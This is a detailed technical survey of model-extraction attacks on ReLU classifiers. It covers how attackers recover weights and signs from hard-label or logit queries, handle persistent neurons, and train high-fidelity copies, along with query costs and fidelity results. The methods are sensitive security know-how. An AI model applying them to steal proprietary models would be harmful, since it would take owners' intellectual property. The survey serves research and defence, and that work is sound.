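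Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues claim that the whole attack takes polynomially many queries and polynomial time. They report using a standard server with graphics processors to recover a CIFAR-10 classifier with four hidden layers, 832 neurons and 935,370 parameters. They note that the attack can't recover a neuron that doesn't affect the shape of the decision boundary.

### What the tests read from inside the network

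The CIFAR-10 result is weaker evidence than it appears. Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, point out that the experiments on this trained network were white-box evaluations, which had access to the victim's internals. The sign-recovery program calculated the normals from the victim's actual weights and used its internal values to tell when a neuron switched. A real attacker would have to work out the normals and the switches from labels.

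This is difficult because the attacker has to distinguish real bends from false ones caused by errors in the measured normals. Long steps may miss a bend, but short steps use many queries. After every bend caused by an earlier layer, the attacker also has to measure a new normal very accurately before continuing. All this has to be repeated at hundreds of points for every neuron.

Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues later added a complete black-box attack to their paper. It targeted an untrained network with 32 inputs, three hidden layers of 32 neurons and ten outputs. The weight vectors within each hidden layer were orthogonal, and the biases made each neuron active on about half of the sampled inputs.

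Ito and colleagues explain why this construction makes signs much easier to find. The attacker can find intersection points where every neuron in the earlier layers is active. From such a point, a walk on the inactive side leaves all the later layers unchanged until an earlier neuron switches. If a later neuron switches first, the attacker must be on the active side, so no vote is needed. Trained networks rarely have such points, so the demonstration doesn't show that boundary walking works on them from labels alone.

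### Neurons that never switch off

Even with perfect measurements, the attacker can only recover a neuron after finding inputs where it switches between active and inactive. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2025) argues that some neurons in deep networks switch too rarely for the attacker to find such inputs. The paper distinguishes dead neurons, which are inactive on practically every input, from persistent neurons, which are almost always active. A neuron is ε-persistent for a given distribution of inputs if its probability of being inactive is at most ε.

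An attacker can leave out a dead neuron and the copy will still behave the same on practically every input. But a persistent neuron always passes its value on to the next layer, so leaving it out gives every calculation in that layer the wrong inputs.

Ito and colleagues trained five networks on MNIST and five on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing. Each network had 20 layers, with 256 neurons per hidden layer. Average accuracy was 94.7% on MNIST and 84.8% on Fashion-MNIST. They then fed the networks random noise drawn from a normal distribution and measured how often each neuron was active. In each layer, they found the neuron that was least often active and the one that was least often inactive. The probability that the first was active and the probability that the second was inactive both fell roughly exponentially with depth.

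They also collected a million intersection points and counted how many belonged to each neuron. The count for a neuron that is active with probability p was roughly proportional to 2p(1 − p), the chance that it is active on one of two random inputs and inactive on the other. This chance is 0.5 for a neuron that is active half the time and about 0.000002 for one that is inactive on one input in a million. The attacker would therefore have to collect about 250,000 times as many points to find the same number for the second neuron.

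More intersection points from other neurons don't make up for a missing persistent neuron. Ito and colleagues left one persistent neuron out of layer 9 and tried to recover signatures in layer 10. The error shrank at first as they used more points per neuron, then levelled off. It was smaller in wider networks, where one neuron matters less, but an attacker can't choose the width of the victim network.

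Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues based their polynomial-time claim on the assumption that an attacker can find enough intersection points for every neuron with polynomially many queries, and they considered persistent neurons rare. Ito and colleagues showed that this assumption becomes unrealistic in the deep networks they trained. Their evidence for exponential growth comes from experiments with random Gaussian inputs, so it doesn't rule out a search that makes rare switches easier to find. However, nobody has shown that such a search would work for every neuron, and no search can find a switch for a neuron that is active on every possible input.

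### Recovering a persistent neuron through the next layer

Ito and colleagues' own solution, cross-layer extraction, doesn't need the persistent neuron to switch. The neuron's ReLU always passes its input through unchanged, so the neuron adds a weighted sum of its inputs to each neuron in the next layer. The attacker can recover this sum from the points where the next layer's neurons switch.

Suppose a neuron S = ReLU(x₁ + 3x₂ + 100) sits next to P in the first layer and is active on every input the attacker tries. A second-layer neuron T has the value P + 2S − 210 before its ReLU. While S is active, this is

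$$P + 2(x_1 + 3x_2 + 100) - 210 = P + 2x_1 + 6x_2 - 10.$$

The attacker treats P, x₁ and x₂ as three separate inputs to T and calculates T's weights from its intersection points as before. The result is a multiple of (1, 2, 6), and the last two numbers give S's signature. The attacker can't find S's bias or sign but doesn't need them, because the copy can pass 2x₁ + 6x₂ straight to T without a ReLU and give T a bias of −10.

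Comparing intersection points becomes harder because P is calculated from x₁ and x₂. Wherever P is active, the attacker could write the same boundary with different weights on P, x₁ and x₂. The attacker therefore has to compare more than two points at once, including some where P is active and some where it isn't. In tests on MNIST networks, three points were enough to recognise a matching group for layers of 128 or 256 neurons, and four were enough for layers of 64.

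If a layer has several persistent neurons, each neuron in the next layer receives a different mixture of their outputs. The attacker can't separate these mixtures into the original neurons, but can collect as many independent mixtures as there are persistent neurons and use those in the copy instead. Any such set gives the next layer the same information as the original neurons.

Ito and colleagues tested this on networks with 1, 2 and 13 persistent neurons in the fourth layer. Each time, the number of independent mixtures matched the number of persistent neurons. The directions covered by the recovered mixtures differed from the true ones by an angle of about 10⁻⁸. The tests assumed that the attacker could locate intersection points without error, and they describe both their attack and the original one as entirely theoretical.

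The resulting copy matches the victim only while the persistent neurons stay active and the dead ones stay inactive. In the example, S is inactive at (200, −200), where T outputs 389 in the victim and 0 in the copy. If there are *n* persistent and *m* dead neurons, and each leaves its usual state with probability at most ε, the copy is correct with probability at least 1 − (*n* + *m*)ε. With 20 such neurons and an ε of one in a million, at most 20 inputs in a million could give a different result. This bound holds only for inputs drawn from the distribution used to measure ε. Someone can still tell the copy from the victim by choosing an input that switches one of these neurons.

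### Signs without new queries

In September 2026, Ito and colleagues replaced boundary walking with a calculation that reuses the intersection points and normals from signature recovery. It relies on the fact that the normal on a neuron's inactive side is a combination of the weights of other active neurons, while the normal on its active side also contains a multiple of the neuron's own weights.

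At (1, 1) in the two-neuron example, the normals are (1, 1) and (7, −2). The first is a multiple of Q's weights, so P must be inactive on that side. The second isn't, so P must be active there. This exact test works whenever the weights of the other neurons that might be active don't span the whole space. In the first layer of a network with 784 inputs and 128 neurons per layer, the weights of the other 127 neurons span at most 127 of the 784 dimensions, so the test can find every sign.

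In deeper layers, the other neurons usually cover all the directions the attacker can reach. In that case, the cosine method compares the neuron's signature with both normals. The cosine of the angle between two directions is close to 1 or −1 if they are nearly parallel and 0 if they are at right angles. For P's signature, (2, −1), the cosine is 0.98 with the active side's normal and 0.32 with the other.

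In a wide layer the difference is much smaller because each neuron contributes only a small part of the normal. At a single point the inactive side may even have the larger cosine, so the attacker squares the cosines and averages the difference between the two sides over many points. Before comparing directions, the method corrects for distortion by earlier layers and for directions that many neurons in the layer share. Ito and colleagues calculated, under simplified assumptions, that about 45 points should usually give a clear answer.

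The two methods were compared on an MNIST network with five hidden layers of 128 neurons, using 50 intersection points per neuron and excluding persistent and dead neurons.

| Layer | Neurons tested | Correct signs, cosine method | Correct signs, boundary walking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 128 | 127 | 105 |
| 3 | 128 | 128 | 85 |
| 4 | 128 | 128 | 80 |
| 5 | 126 | 123 | 67 |
| All | 510 | 506 | 337 |

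The cosine method's four errors all had low confidence, and the exact test corrected them once most of the other signs were known. Boundary walking had fewer points than its designers recommend, so the comparison shows that the cosine method needs less data, not that walking always fails. Both methods also started with exact signatures and weights for the earlier layers, so recovering 506 correct signs doesn't amount to extracting this network.

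### A complete attack on small trained networks

Ito and colleagues also had to deal with false signatures to make the attack complete. Intersection points from a later layer can pass the comparison and be mistaken for a neuron in the current layer. To detect this, the attacker predicts where else the supposed neuron's boundary should cross the decision boundary and checks for a bend there. Several intersection points can also lie on the same flat piece of the decision boundary, as seen from a middle layer, so the attacker mistakes that piece for a neuron's boundary. The attacker rejects this kind of false signature because it lines up with one of the two measured normals at practically every point in the group.

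Some genuine signatures are incomplete because a neuron in the previous layer is inactive at every intersection point found so far. The attacker moves along the crease towards a region where that neuron becomes active and looks for a new intersection point there. If no such point exists, cross-layer extraction can supply the missing weight. Finally, the attacker checks all the signs in a layer against the measured normals and flips any sign if doing so improves the match.

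With these additions, Ito and colleagues extracted four trained networks using only their predicted labels. They describe this as the first complete black-box demonstration on trained deep ReLU networks with label-only access. Each network had 784 inputs, four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons, and ten outputs, for a total of about 14,000 parameters.

| Training data | Hidden layers | Queries | Time to recover signatures | Label agreement on Gaussian inputs |
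|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4 | 5.3 billion | 25 seconds | 98.477% |
| MNIST | 6 | 106 billion | 66 minutes | 99.948% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 4 | 5.3 billion | 2.5 minutes | 100.000% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 6 | 106 billion | 47 minutes | 99.744% |

Sign recovery took under two minutes for each network with four hidden layers. In the six-layer networks, the third layer alone took about seven minutes for MNIST and ten for Fashion-MNIST. These times exclude the collection of intersection points, which used nearly all the queries. Ito and colleagues do not report how long the collection took. The attack collected 20,000 points for each four-layer network and 400,000 for each six-layer network, using about 265,000 queries per point. Recovering signatures added at most about 13 million queries per layer, and recovering signs added none.

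Two extra layers raised the number of queries twentyfold. Ito and colleagues chose the number of points and tested only two depths, so this increase doesn't show how fast the number of queries must grow with depth. The results also don't settle the dispute over persistent neurons, because they found none in these four networks.

The attack recovered every neuron except those that were active on at most 1% of Gaussian inputs. With each neuron's weights scaled to length 1, the largest error in a hidden neuron's signature was less than 0.00001. Ito and colleagues suggest that numerical errors and the missing neurons may explain the remaining disagreements. The four-layer MNIST network had no missing neurons, so its 1.5% disagreement probably comes from numerical errors.

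Agreement on labels is the right test because labels alone can't determine the logits. Doubling all the logits, or adding the same amount to each, doesn't change any label. Ito and colleagues measured agreement on 100,000 Gaussian inputs per network but didn't report it for real images of digits or clothing.

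## How closely each kind of copy matches the original

Training a network twice on the same data gives different results, because training normally starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order. This limits how closely a trained copy can match the victim. The copy's label for an input depends partly on chance when the victim's answers don't settle what that label should be. Calculating the weights instead avoids this randomness but introduces numerical errors, which can be large even when the copy gives the same label as the victim on nearly every test image.

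### How much chance costs a trained copy

Jagielski and colleagues measured the effect of chance on Fashion-MNIST classifiers. They gave the attacker the victim's own training images and the exact details of its training. The attacker queried the victim on these images and trained copies on the answers by ordinary gradient descent. In some runs the copy started from the same random weights as the victim, took the images in the same random order, or both. One source of randomness always remained, because a graphics processor can round the same calculation differently from one run to the next. The researchers repeated each run ten times and measured how often the labels agreed:

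| Inputs | Nothing fixed | Same starting weights | Same data order | Both the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test images | 93.4% | 93.1% | 93.2% | 93.7% |
| Adversarial examples | 67.1% | 65.3% | 65.4% | 73.6% |
| Uniformly random inputs | 60.2% | 59.0% | 60.2% | 65.7% |

The adversarial examples were test images with the pixels shifted by about a tenth of the brightness range, in the direction that raises the victim's error.

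Fixing both the starting weights and the data order raised agreement on test images by only 0.3 points. Much of the 93.4% agreement comes from the networks' accuracy, because they labelled about 90% of the test images correctly, and two networks that are each wrong on only 10% must agree on at least 80%. On adversarial and random inputs, where the training images do little to determine the labels, the networks disagreed on a third or more of the labels when neither the starting weights nor the data order was fixed.

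Most of the disagreement on test images was over unusual ones. Jagielski and colleagues used several measures to rank the images by how typical each was of its class. By the two best measures, nearly all of the 90 models they had trained gave the same labels to the more typical half.

The paper describes the figures in one place as agreement among the ten copies and in another as agreement with the victim. The difference matters for the last column, where the copies have the same starting weights and data order and so differ from each other only through rounding. The victim also differs from the copies in its training labels, because it trained on the official labels and they trained on its answers.

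Jagielski and colleagues conclude that even an attacker with the victim's exact training set can't get above about 93.4% agreement with the victim's model. Their experiment supports this only for one dataset, Fashion-MNIST, and one way of training. The attacker used a fixed set of images and never sent new queries in the regions where the copies disagreed. In another experiment in the paper, a trained copy of a Fashion-MNIST classifier had 95% agreement before the researchers tried to improve it, so 93.4% isn't a general limit even for that dataset.

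Xiao, Hu and colleagues, in *Unlocking High-Fidelity Learning* (2025), got a similar result with ActiveThief, an attack that chooses its queries by active learning. Although they gave the attack the victim's architecture, starting weights, training images and optimiser settings, its copy of a CIFAR classifier agreed with the victim on only 94.25% of test images.

### A lower bound for one class of learners

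Jagielski and colleagues also cite a theoretical result by Das and colleagues on deep networks with random weights. It covers statistical-query learners, which use only noisy averages of quantities computed over the data. Jagielski and colleagues count gradient descent among these methods because each step follows an average slope of the loss. Das and colleagues proved that, for random networks with binary inputs and a single binary output, the number of samples such a learner needs grows exponentially with depth.

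The proof doesn't cover trained networks, which are far from random. A trained copy can come close to such a network on ordinary images. The MixMatch copy of a CIFAR-10 classifier agreed with the original 93.99% of the time after 4,000 queries. Jagielski and colleagues accept that an efficient learner may exist for victims that differ from deep random networks in some useful way.

The bound also does not apply to cryptanalytic attacks. To locate a corner with five queries, the attacker compares exact outputs at individual inputs, and a noisy average over many inputs would blur the corner. Carlini and colleagues point out that the work on statistical queries leaves open how hard extraction is for such attacks. We therefore can't infer from the bound whether an attacker could calculate the weights of a deep random network.

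However, every attack that relies on queries has bad cases. Jagielski and colleagues built networks that require exponentially many queries to copy exactly. These networks have hidden layers of 3*k* neurons and return zero everywhere except inside a small box, which restricts *k* of the inputs to a narrow range. If each input can take 256 values, like a pixel in an ordinary image, the box could be in 256^*k* places, and a query that returns zero rules out only one of them. With *k* = 10 there are about 10²⁴ places, so no attacker can expect to find the box and copy the network exactly. Yet a high-fidelity copy is easy to make, because a network that returns zero on every input would match the victim almost perfectly on uniform inputs.

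### Training that looks for the victim's neurons

Xiao and colleagues used existing attacks to choose queries and changed how the copy trains. They built on a theorem by Tian about when gradient descent makes a neuron in one network match a neuron in another. Each neuron in the victim's first layer creates a fold in the output where it switches on or off. To learn where the fold is, the copy needs training inputs close to it. One of the copy's neurons must also be active on those inputs, because an inactive ReLU passes back no gradient and its weights don't change. If there are enough such inputs, and training has made the remaining gradients small enough on every input, some neuron in the copy will match the victim's.

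This led to three changes. The first gives the copy five times as many neurons per layer as usual, which makes it more likely that one of them is active near each fold.

The second is to start the copy from a rough estimate of the victim's first-layer weights. The gradient at any input mixes the first-layer weight vectors of the active neurons, so the average gradient over many inputs is also a mixture of these vectors. The attacker can find this average without measuring a single slope. A result known as Stein's lemma gives

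$$\mathbb{E}[\nabla f(x)] = -\,\mathbb{E}[f(x)\,\nabla \log p(x)],$$

where *p* is the probability density of the inputs. For inputs drawn from a standard normal distribution, the right-hand side is simply the average of *f(x)* times *x*. The two-neuron example with output 3P + Q has an average gradient of about (2.46, −0.48), which is 0.98 times P's weights (2, −1) plus 0.5 times Q's weights (1, 1). One mixture is not enough to separate the two neurons, but each further output of the victim gives another. Xiao and colleagues then use sparse dictionary learning, which looks for a small set of simple vectors that could have produced all the mixtures.

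The estimates are crude. They were closer to the victim's first-layer weights than random starting weights were, by about 16% for the small MNIST and Fashion-MNIST networks, 6% for a CIFAR-10 network, and less than 2% for two text classifiers.

The third change is a final round of training on all the queried inputs, so that the earliest queries count as much as the latest. The table shows agreement on test data for two data-free attacks and ActiveThief, all against victims that returned probabilities.

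| Victim | Attack | Usual training | Estimated start only | Wider copy only | All three changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Truong and colleagues' | 58.63% | 76.42% | 92.66% | 94.32% |
| Fashion-MNIST | MAZE | 71.47% | 78.02% | 92.53% | 96.50% |
| CIFAR-10 | Truong and colleagues' | 91.35% | 91.72% | 97.92% | 98.99% |
| CIFAR-10 | MAZE | 68.82% | 70.84% | 71.58% | 82.54% |
| CIFAR-10 | ActiveThief | 83.54% | 84.07% | 87.34% | 87.86% |

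Widening the copy usually brought it closest to the victim model. The extra parameters alone don't explain this, because other ways of adding them did worse. With Truong and colleagues' attack on CIFAR-10, a copy three times as wide as usual agreed with the victim on 97.83% of test images, compared with 92.15% for three separate copies combined and 82.80% for a deeper, somewhat larger network.

The best Fashion-MNIST result is about three points above the 93.4% limit that Jagielski and colleagues proposed. The two experiments are not directly comparable, since the later attack had a different victim and a budget of ten million queries, but the result shows that an attacker can exceed 93.4% by training alone. Some of the largest gains, however, started from very poor copies. Knowing the victim's architecture also helped on Fashion-MNIST, where the best agreement fell from 96.50% to 87.41%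 when the copy had a different architecture. A similar mismatch on CIFAR-10 barely lowered agreement.

Xiao and colleagues also checked whether the copies contained the victim's neurons. They ran 512 inputs through both networks and counted a victim neuron as matched if some neuron in the copy gave nearly proportional outputs. Each of the three changes increased the number of matches, and the data-free attacks matched many more neurons than ActiveThief did. But even the stricter of their two thresholds, a cosine of 0.99, allows an angle of about eight degrees between the two lists of outputs, while a cryptanalytic attack on a small network gets the weights themselves right to many decimal places. Their theoretical argument is also weaker support for copying deep networks, because the number of queries it requires grows exponentially with the number of layers. Their agreement figures come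 from test data, so they don't show how these copies behave on random inputs, where the earlier trained copies did worst.

### Large output errors behind matching labels

Calculated copies of small networks agree with their victims more often. When Jagielski and colleagues attacked MNIST classifiers with one hidden layer, agreement on the 10,000 test images was 100% for networks with 12,500, 25,000 and 50,000 parameters, and 99.98% with 100,000 parameters. On CIFAR-10, agreement was 100% for networks with fewer than 200,000 parameters and above 99% for larger ones, though these victims labelled only 29% to 46% of the images correctly.

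A copy can match the victim's labels and still have large errors in its outputs. Suppose the victim gives a photograph the logits 2 for cat, 1 for dog and −1 for horse. A copy that returns 22, 1 and −1 also answers "cat", although its first logit is wrong by 20. The error would show up in the probabilities, since the victim gives cat 0.705 and the copy gives it practically 1.

Carlini and colleagues measured the outputs directly. They ran the earlier attack by Jagielski and colleagues and their own on the same networks and compared each copy with the original:

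| Network | Attack | Largest error on a billion sampled inputs | Upper bound on the error for all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 784-32-1 | Jagielski and colleagues | 2^3.2 (about 9) | 2^4.5 (about 23) |
| 784-32-1 | Carlini and colleagues | 2^−28.8 (2 × 10⁻⁹) | 2^−27.4 (6 × 10⁻⁹) |
| 784-128-1 | Jagielski and colleagues | 2^4.8 (about 28) | 2^5.1 (about 34) |
| 784-128-1 | Carlini and colleagues | 2^−26.4 (1 × 10⁻⁸) | 2^−24.7 (4 × 10⁻⁸) |

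On the smaller network, the newer attack reduced the upper bound by a factor of about four billion. On deeper networks with two or three hidden layers, its upper bounds were all below 10⁻⁷.

The networks in this table have a single output, while the copies with 99.98% to 100% agreement were of ten-class classifiers. Neither paper gives both label agreement and worst-case output error for the same network. We therefore know that the same method produced both 99.98% agreement and an output error of 23, but not whether any one copy had both. Occasional bad slope estimates probably explain how the method could produce both results. If about one weight in 10,000 is badly wrong, a network with 784 inputs and 32 hidden neurons should contain two or three such weights. They may do little harm on most images of digits but much more on other inputs.

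The size of the error also depends on the set of inputs. Carlini and colleagues define this set in one place as all inputs with coordinates between 0 and 1, and in another as all permitted inputs whose length is less than the number of coordinates. With 784 coordinates, the longest input in the first set has length 28. The second definition allows lengths up to 784, and a wrong weight can cause an error 28 times as large on an input 28 times as long.

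The two error columns also differ in what they can prove. The sampled errors really occurred, but a worse input may exist outside the sample. An upper bound covers every input, but the true worst case may be smaller. One way to get such a bound is to follow the error through the network layer by layer. Biswas and colleagues prove a version of this. If the copy's values entering a layer are wrong by at most *U*, and the victim's values there have length at most *B*, the error leaving the layer is at most

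$$\|\hat A\|\,U + \|\hat A - A\|\,B + \|\hat b - b\|.$$

*A* and *b* are the victim's weights and biases, hats mark the copy's weights and biases, and ‖*A*‖ is the largest factor by which the matrix *A* can stretch a vector. The first term is the error passed on from earlier layers, the second comes from wrong weights, and the third comes from wrong biases.

Carlini and colleagues print a shorter formula that leaves out the first term's effect. As printed, it can't be a valid bound in general, because even a layer with perfect weights passes on the errors it receives. The omission may be a slip in the text. They also had a second method for small networks. The sampled errors don't depend on the formula and show a gap of the same size between the two attacks.

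Before Carlini and colleagues could compare a copy's weights with the original's, they had to match the neurons of the two networks. This failed for some networks, even though the copy's outputs differed from the original's by no more than 2⁻⁴⁵ on practically all sampled inputs. They suspect that these networks have symmetries beyond reordering and rescaling. If so, a copy can reproduce the original's outputs almost perfectly without having recognisably the same weights.

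### Repairing a calculated copy by training

To repair their calculated copies, Jagielski and colleagues kept the hidden layer's weights $\hat A$ and biases $\hat b$ and looked for corrections that minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_x\,\big\|\,f(x) - \big(W_1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\hat A x + \hat b + W_0) + W_2\big)\big\|.$$

Gradient descent adjusts only $W_0$, which corrects the hidden biases, and the output layer's weights $W_1$ and biases $W_2$. In an MNIST classifier with 128 hidden neurons, this leaves 1,418 numbers to learn out of 101,770. An attacker who trains the whole copy has to learn all 101,770, and many different settings fit the victim model's outputs about equally well. Chance has much less effect on the copy when most of the weights are already set.

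With this repair, agreement on MNIST was 100% for networks with 50,000 and 100,000 parameters, 99.95% with 200,000 and 99.31% with 400,000. In the worst case that Jagielski and colleagues describe, the repair raised agreement from 80% to 99.75% for a copy with 128 hidden neurons. They don't name the dataset, and the 80% seems inconsistent with their average of 99.98% for MNIST networks of that size. That average comes from five attacks, so one result of 80% would have lowered it to 96% or less.

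The repair leaves the wrong hidden weights in place, so it can restore the labels on ordinary images without making the copy accurate everywhere. Carlini and colleagues instead corrected the hidden weights, which addresses the cause of the error.

Gradient matching, which Milli and colleagues had already used, adds information about slopes to a learning-based attack. The copy trains by minimising

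$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[H\big(f(x_i),\hat f(x_i)\big) + \alpha\,\big\|\nabla f(x_i) - \nabla \hat f(x_i)\big\|^2\Big],$$

where *H* is the cross-entropy loss and α sets how much the gradients count. Two functions can agree at a point and still move apart in every direction from it, and the second term penalises this. In a preliminary test by Jagielski and colleagues, gradient matching raised agreement on Fashion-MNIST from 95% to 96.5%. It assumes a victim that returns gradients, which few do.

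### Completing a partly recovered network

In a deep network, the calculation may recover only some of the neurons, often with uncertain signs. In an October 2026 working draft, Biswas and colleagues studied whether training can turn such a partial recovery into a useful classifier. Their method starts from the signatures of individual neurons. It estimates the biases from intersection points, fits a new output layer to the victim's labels and searches for signs that improve agreement. It then trains everything except the directions of the recovered weight vectors.

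The two CIFAR-10 victims had four hidden layers with 832 neurons in total. One used ReLU and the other used Leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative values by 0.01 instead of setting them to zero, so an inactive neuron still passes on a little information. For comparison, Biswas and colleagues trained copies by distillation on the victim's labels.

| | ReLU victim | Leaky ReLU victim |
|---|---|---|
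| Neurons with an accepted signature | 499 of 832 | 807 of 832 |
| Correct signs, averaged over layers | 53.1% | 53.7% |
| Victim's accuracy | 51.79% | 51.18% |
| Combined method: accuracy | 46.60% | 46.60% |
| Combined method: agreement | 56.40% | 58.29% |
| Distillation: agreement | 50.33% | 52.86% |
| Combined method: agreement on artificial inputs | 33.65% | 33.83% |
| Distillation: agreement on artificial inputs | 21.73% | 22.46% |

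The artificial inputs were samples from uniform and wide Gaussian distributions. The combined method did better than distillation in every comparison, but it used information that no real attacker would have. The program that found the signatures read the victim's logits, gradients and hidden values, and used the true weights of earlier layers to work on later ones. For the Leaky ReLU victim, it accepted only signatures that were close enough to the true ones. The images used to measure agreement had also helped decide when to stop training, which may have raised the scores a little. Biswas and colleagues say that these experiments don't establish an attack from labels alone.

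Even with this help, a copy built from signatures for 97% of the neurons disagreed with the victim on four in ten images. Wrong signs are a likely reason, since the recovered signs were hardly more accurate than random guesses and later training can only partly compensate for errors in them.

The same method appeared much more accurate on easy data. Biswas and colleagues also attacked a network with 256 hidden neurons, trained on artificial clusters of points. They recovered 139 signatures, about half of them with the right sign, and the copy agreed with the victim on all 5,000 evaluation inputs. In a separate run on this network, fitting the output layer alone raised agreement from 14% to 100%. The clusters are so far apart that almost any set of hidden neurons can separate them. The copy that agreed perfectly on the clusters matched the victim only 43% of the time on the uniform and Gaussian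 inputs.

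## What each attack costs in queries and computing time

Jagielski and colleagues used about 150,000 queries to calculate the weights of a digit classifier with 12,500 parameters. Their copy gave the same label as the original on every test image. They also used about 130,000 queries to train a copy of an image classifier with 193 million parameters, and this copy was 12 points less accurate than the original.

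The table puts these results beside three from Carlini and colleagues. The queries per parameter are arithmetic from the published figures.

| Victim and attack | Parameters | Queries | Queries per parameter (arithmetic) | Goal reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, weights calculated by Jagielski and colleagues | 12,500 | 2^17.2 (151,000) | 12 | Fidelity: 100% on test images |
| 784-128-1, weights calculated by Carlini and colleagues | 100,480 | 2^21.5 (3.0 million) | 30 | Functional equivalence: largest sampled error 1 × 10⁻⁸ |
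| 80-40-20-1, same attack | 4,020 | 2^18.5 (371,000) | 92 | Functional equivalence: largest sampled error 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 10-10-10-1, same attack | 210 | 2^16.0 (66,000) | 312 | Functional equivalence: largest sampled error 1 × 10⁻¹³ |
| ImageNet classifier, copy trained by Jagielski and colleagues | 193 million | about 130,000 | 0.0007 | Task accuracy: 84.81% top-5 |

Carlini and colleagues' parameter counts leave out the biases. With its 21 biases included, the smallest network's ratio would be 284.

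### Why training needs so few queries per parameter

A cryptanalytic attack has to measure every weight. The one-layer attack needs at least four queries per weight. The attacker uses two to find the weight's size, one on each side of the critical point, and two more to compare its sign with that of the first weight. Jagielski and colleagues used about 12 queries per parameter, and this ratio stayed the same for networks with 12,500 to 400,000 parameters.

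For *d* inputs and *h* hidden neurons, the paper calculates that the number of queries grows in proportion to *dh*. Most of these queries measure the weights, since the search for critical points takes only about *h* log *h* queries and sign recovery takes three per neuron. The paper also argues that, without other information, no attack can reduce the number of queries by more than a constant factor, because there are *dh* unknown weights. At 12 queries per parameter, a network with 193 million parameters would take 2.3 billion queries, assuming the attack worked on such a network.

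A learning-based attack doesn't recover any of the victim's weights, so the victim's size doesn't determine the number of queries. The attacker needs enough labels from the victim to learn the task, but gets the images from another source. In the ImageNet attack, each of these images contained 150,528 numbers.

An attacker without outside images needs far more queries. Data-free extraction used 20 million queries, about 150 times as many as the ImageNet attack, on a classifier that sorts small photographs into only ten classes. An attacker who had the victim's training images but not their labels made a fairly accurate copy with only 250 queries.

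### Why small deep networks cost more per parameter

Extracting the 210-parameter network took about ten times as many queries per parameter as extracting the one with 100,480. This is partly because the attacker has to do some of the work once per neuron, such as finding its critical points, however few weights the neuron has. Each hidden neuron has ten incoming weights in the smaller network and 784 in the larger one. The smaller network took fewer queries per hidden neuron, about 3,300 compared with 23,000.

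Deeper networks also take more queries to attack. In a network with one hidden layer, a long enough random line normally crosses each neuron's boundary once. In a deeper network the boundaries bend, so the line may cross one neuron's boundary several times and miss another's. The attacker therefore keeps finding the same neurons while searching for the rest. If 20 neurons turned up equally often, the attacker would have to find 72 critical points on average to see each neuron once, and the attack needs at least two critical points per neuron.

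The attacker also has to measure a signature at each point before knowing which layer the point belongs to, and then discards the results from deeper layers. From the second layer onwards, each measurement usually gives only part of a signature, so the attacker needs several measurements per neuron.

Foerster and colleagues counted queries for individual layers, which helps to separate the effect of depth from that of size:

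| Layer attacked | Parameters in the layer | Queries | Queries per parameter (arithmetic) | Time to recover signatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second of two, 128 neurons, random data | 16,512 | 4.2 million | 253 | 13 minutes |
| Second of two, 64 neurons, MNIST | 4,096 | 3.1 million | 745 | 8 minutes |
| First of eight, 16 neurons, MNIST | 12,560 | 5.4 million | 428 | 2.8 hours |
| Second of eight, 16 neurons, MNIST | 272 | 527,000 | 1,900 | 8 minutes |
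| Third of three, 16 neurons, MNIST | 272 | 44 million | 162,000 | 19 hours |

The first of the eight layers has as many inputs and as many neurons as the hidden layer in Jagielski and colleagues' smallest network. Recovering it, with seven more hidden layers after it, took 36 times as many queries as their attack on the whole smaller network. The two groups used different programs, so depth may not explain the whole difference.

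Layer size affects the number of queries per parameter most when layers are very narrow. In the networks trained on random data, a second layer of eight neurons took 713 queries per parameter, while layers with 16 to 128 neurons took about 215 to 265. The 162,000 figure comes from a single run, and the attack's random choices can change the number of queries considerably.

### The claim of 100 times fewer queries

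Carlini and colleagues write in their abstract that their attack needs 100 times fewer queries than prior work. It is easy to take this as a comparison with Jagielski and colleagues, and *Beyond Scalar Probes* presents it that way. The published query counts show that the saving was on deeper networks, compared with the method by Rolnick and Körding:

| Victim | Earlier attack | Queries, earlier attack | Queries, Carlini and colleagues | Change (arithmetic) |
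|---|---|---|---|---|
| 784-32-1 | Jagielski and colleagues | 2^18.2 | 2^19.2 | 2 times as many |
| 784-128-1 | Jagielski and colleagues | 2^20.2 | 2^21.5 | 2.5 times as many |
| 10-10-10-1 | Rolnick and Körding | 2^22 | 2^16.0 | 64 times fewer |
| 10-20-20-1 | Rolnick and Körding | 2^25, without success | 2^17.1 | 240 times fewer |

On networks with one hidden layer, the newer attack used at least twice as many queries as its predecessor but recovered the weights far more precisely. Most of the extra queries probably went into refining the weights. To refit a neuron with 784 incoming weights, the attacker needs roughly 784 new points on the neuron's boundary. If each short search takes about five queries and half the searches find nothing, refitting adds about ten queries per weight. The observed increase was between 12 and 18 queries per parameter.

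### Networks built to be hard

The networks that Jagielski and colleagues built to need exponentially many queries return zero everywhere outside a small box. For each input that the box restricts, three neurons together compute

$$T(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x-a) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x-b) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(x - \tfrac{a+b}{2}\right).$$

This function is zero outside the interval from *a* to *b* and rises to a peak in the middle. Suppose the designer scales the peak to 1, builds one such function for each of *k* inputs, adds them up, subtracts *k* − 1 and applies a ReLU. The result is positive only if all *k* inputs are close to the middle of their intervals. (The scaling printed in the paper gives a peak of only 1/2, which would make the output zero everywhere for two or more inputs, but doubling it repairs the construction.)

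If each input can take *p* values, the designer can choose among *p^k* non-overlapping boxes, so in the worst case the attacker needs on the order of *p^k* queries. With 256 values per input and *k* = 4, that is about 4.3 billion queries for a network with only 12 neurons in its first layer.

A second proof concerns how hard it is to check a copy. It uses the subset-sum problem, which is to decide whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given target. Suppose the list is 3, 5, 9 and the target is 14. A network receives three inputs, each 0 or 1, that select numbers from the list. It uses the same three-neuron function to return a positive value only if the selected numbers add up to 14. The input (0, 1, 1) selects 5 and 9, so this network differs from one that always returns zero. If the target is 13, no selection adds up to it, and the two networks are equivalent.

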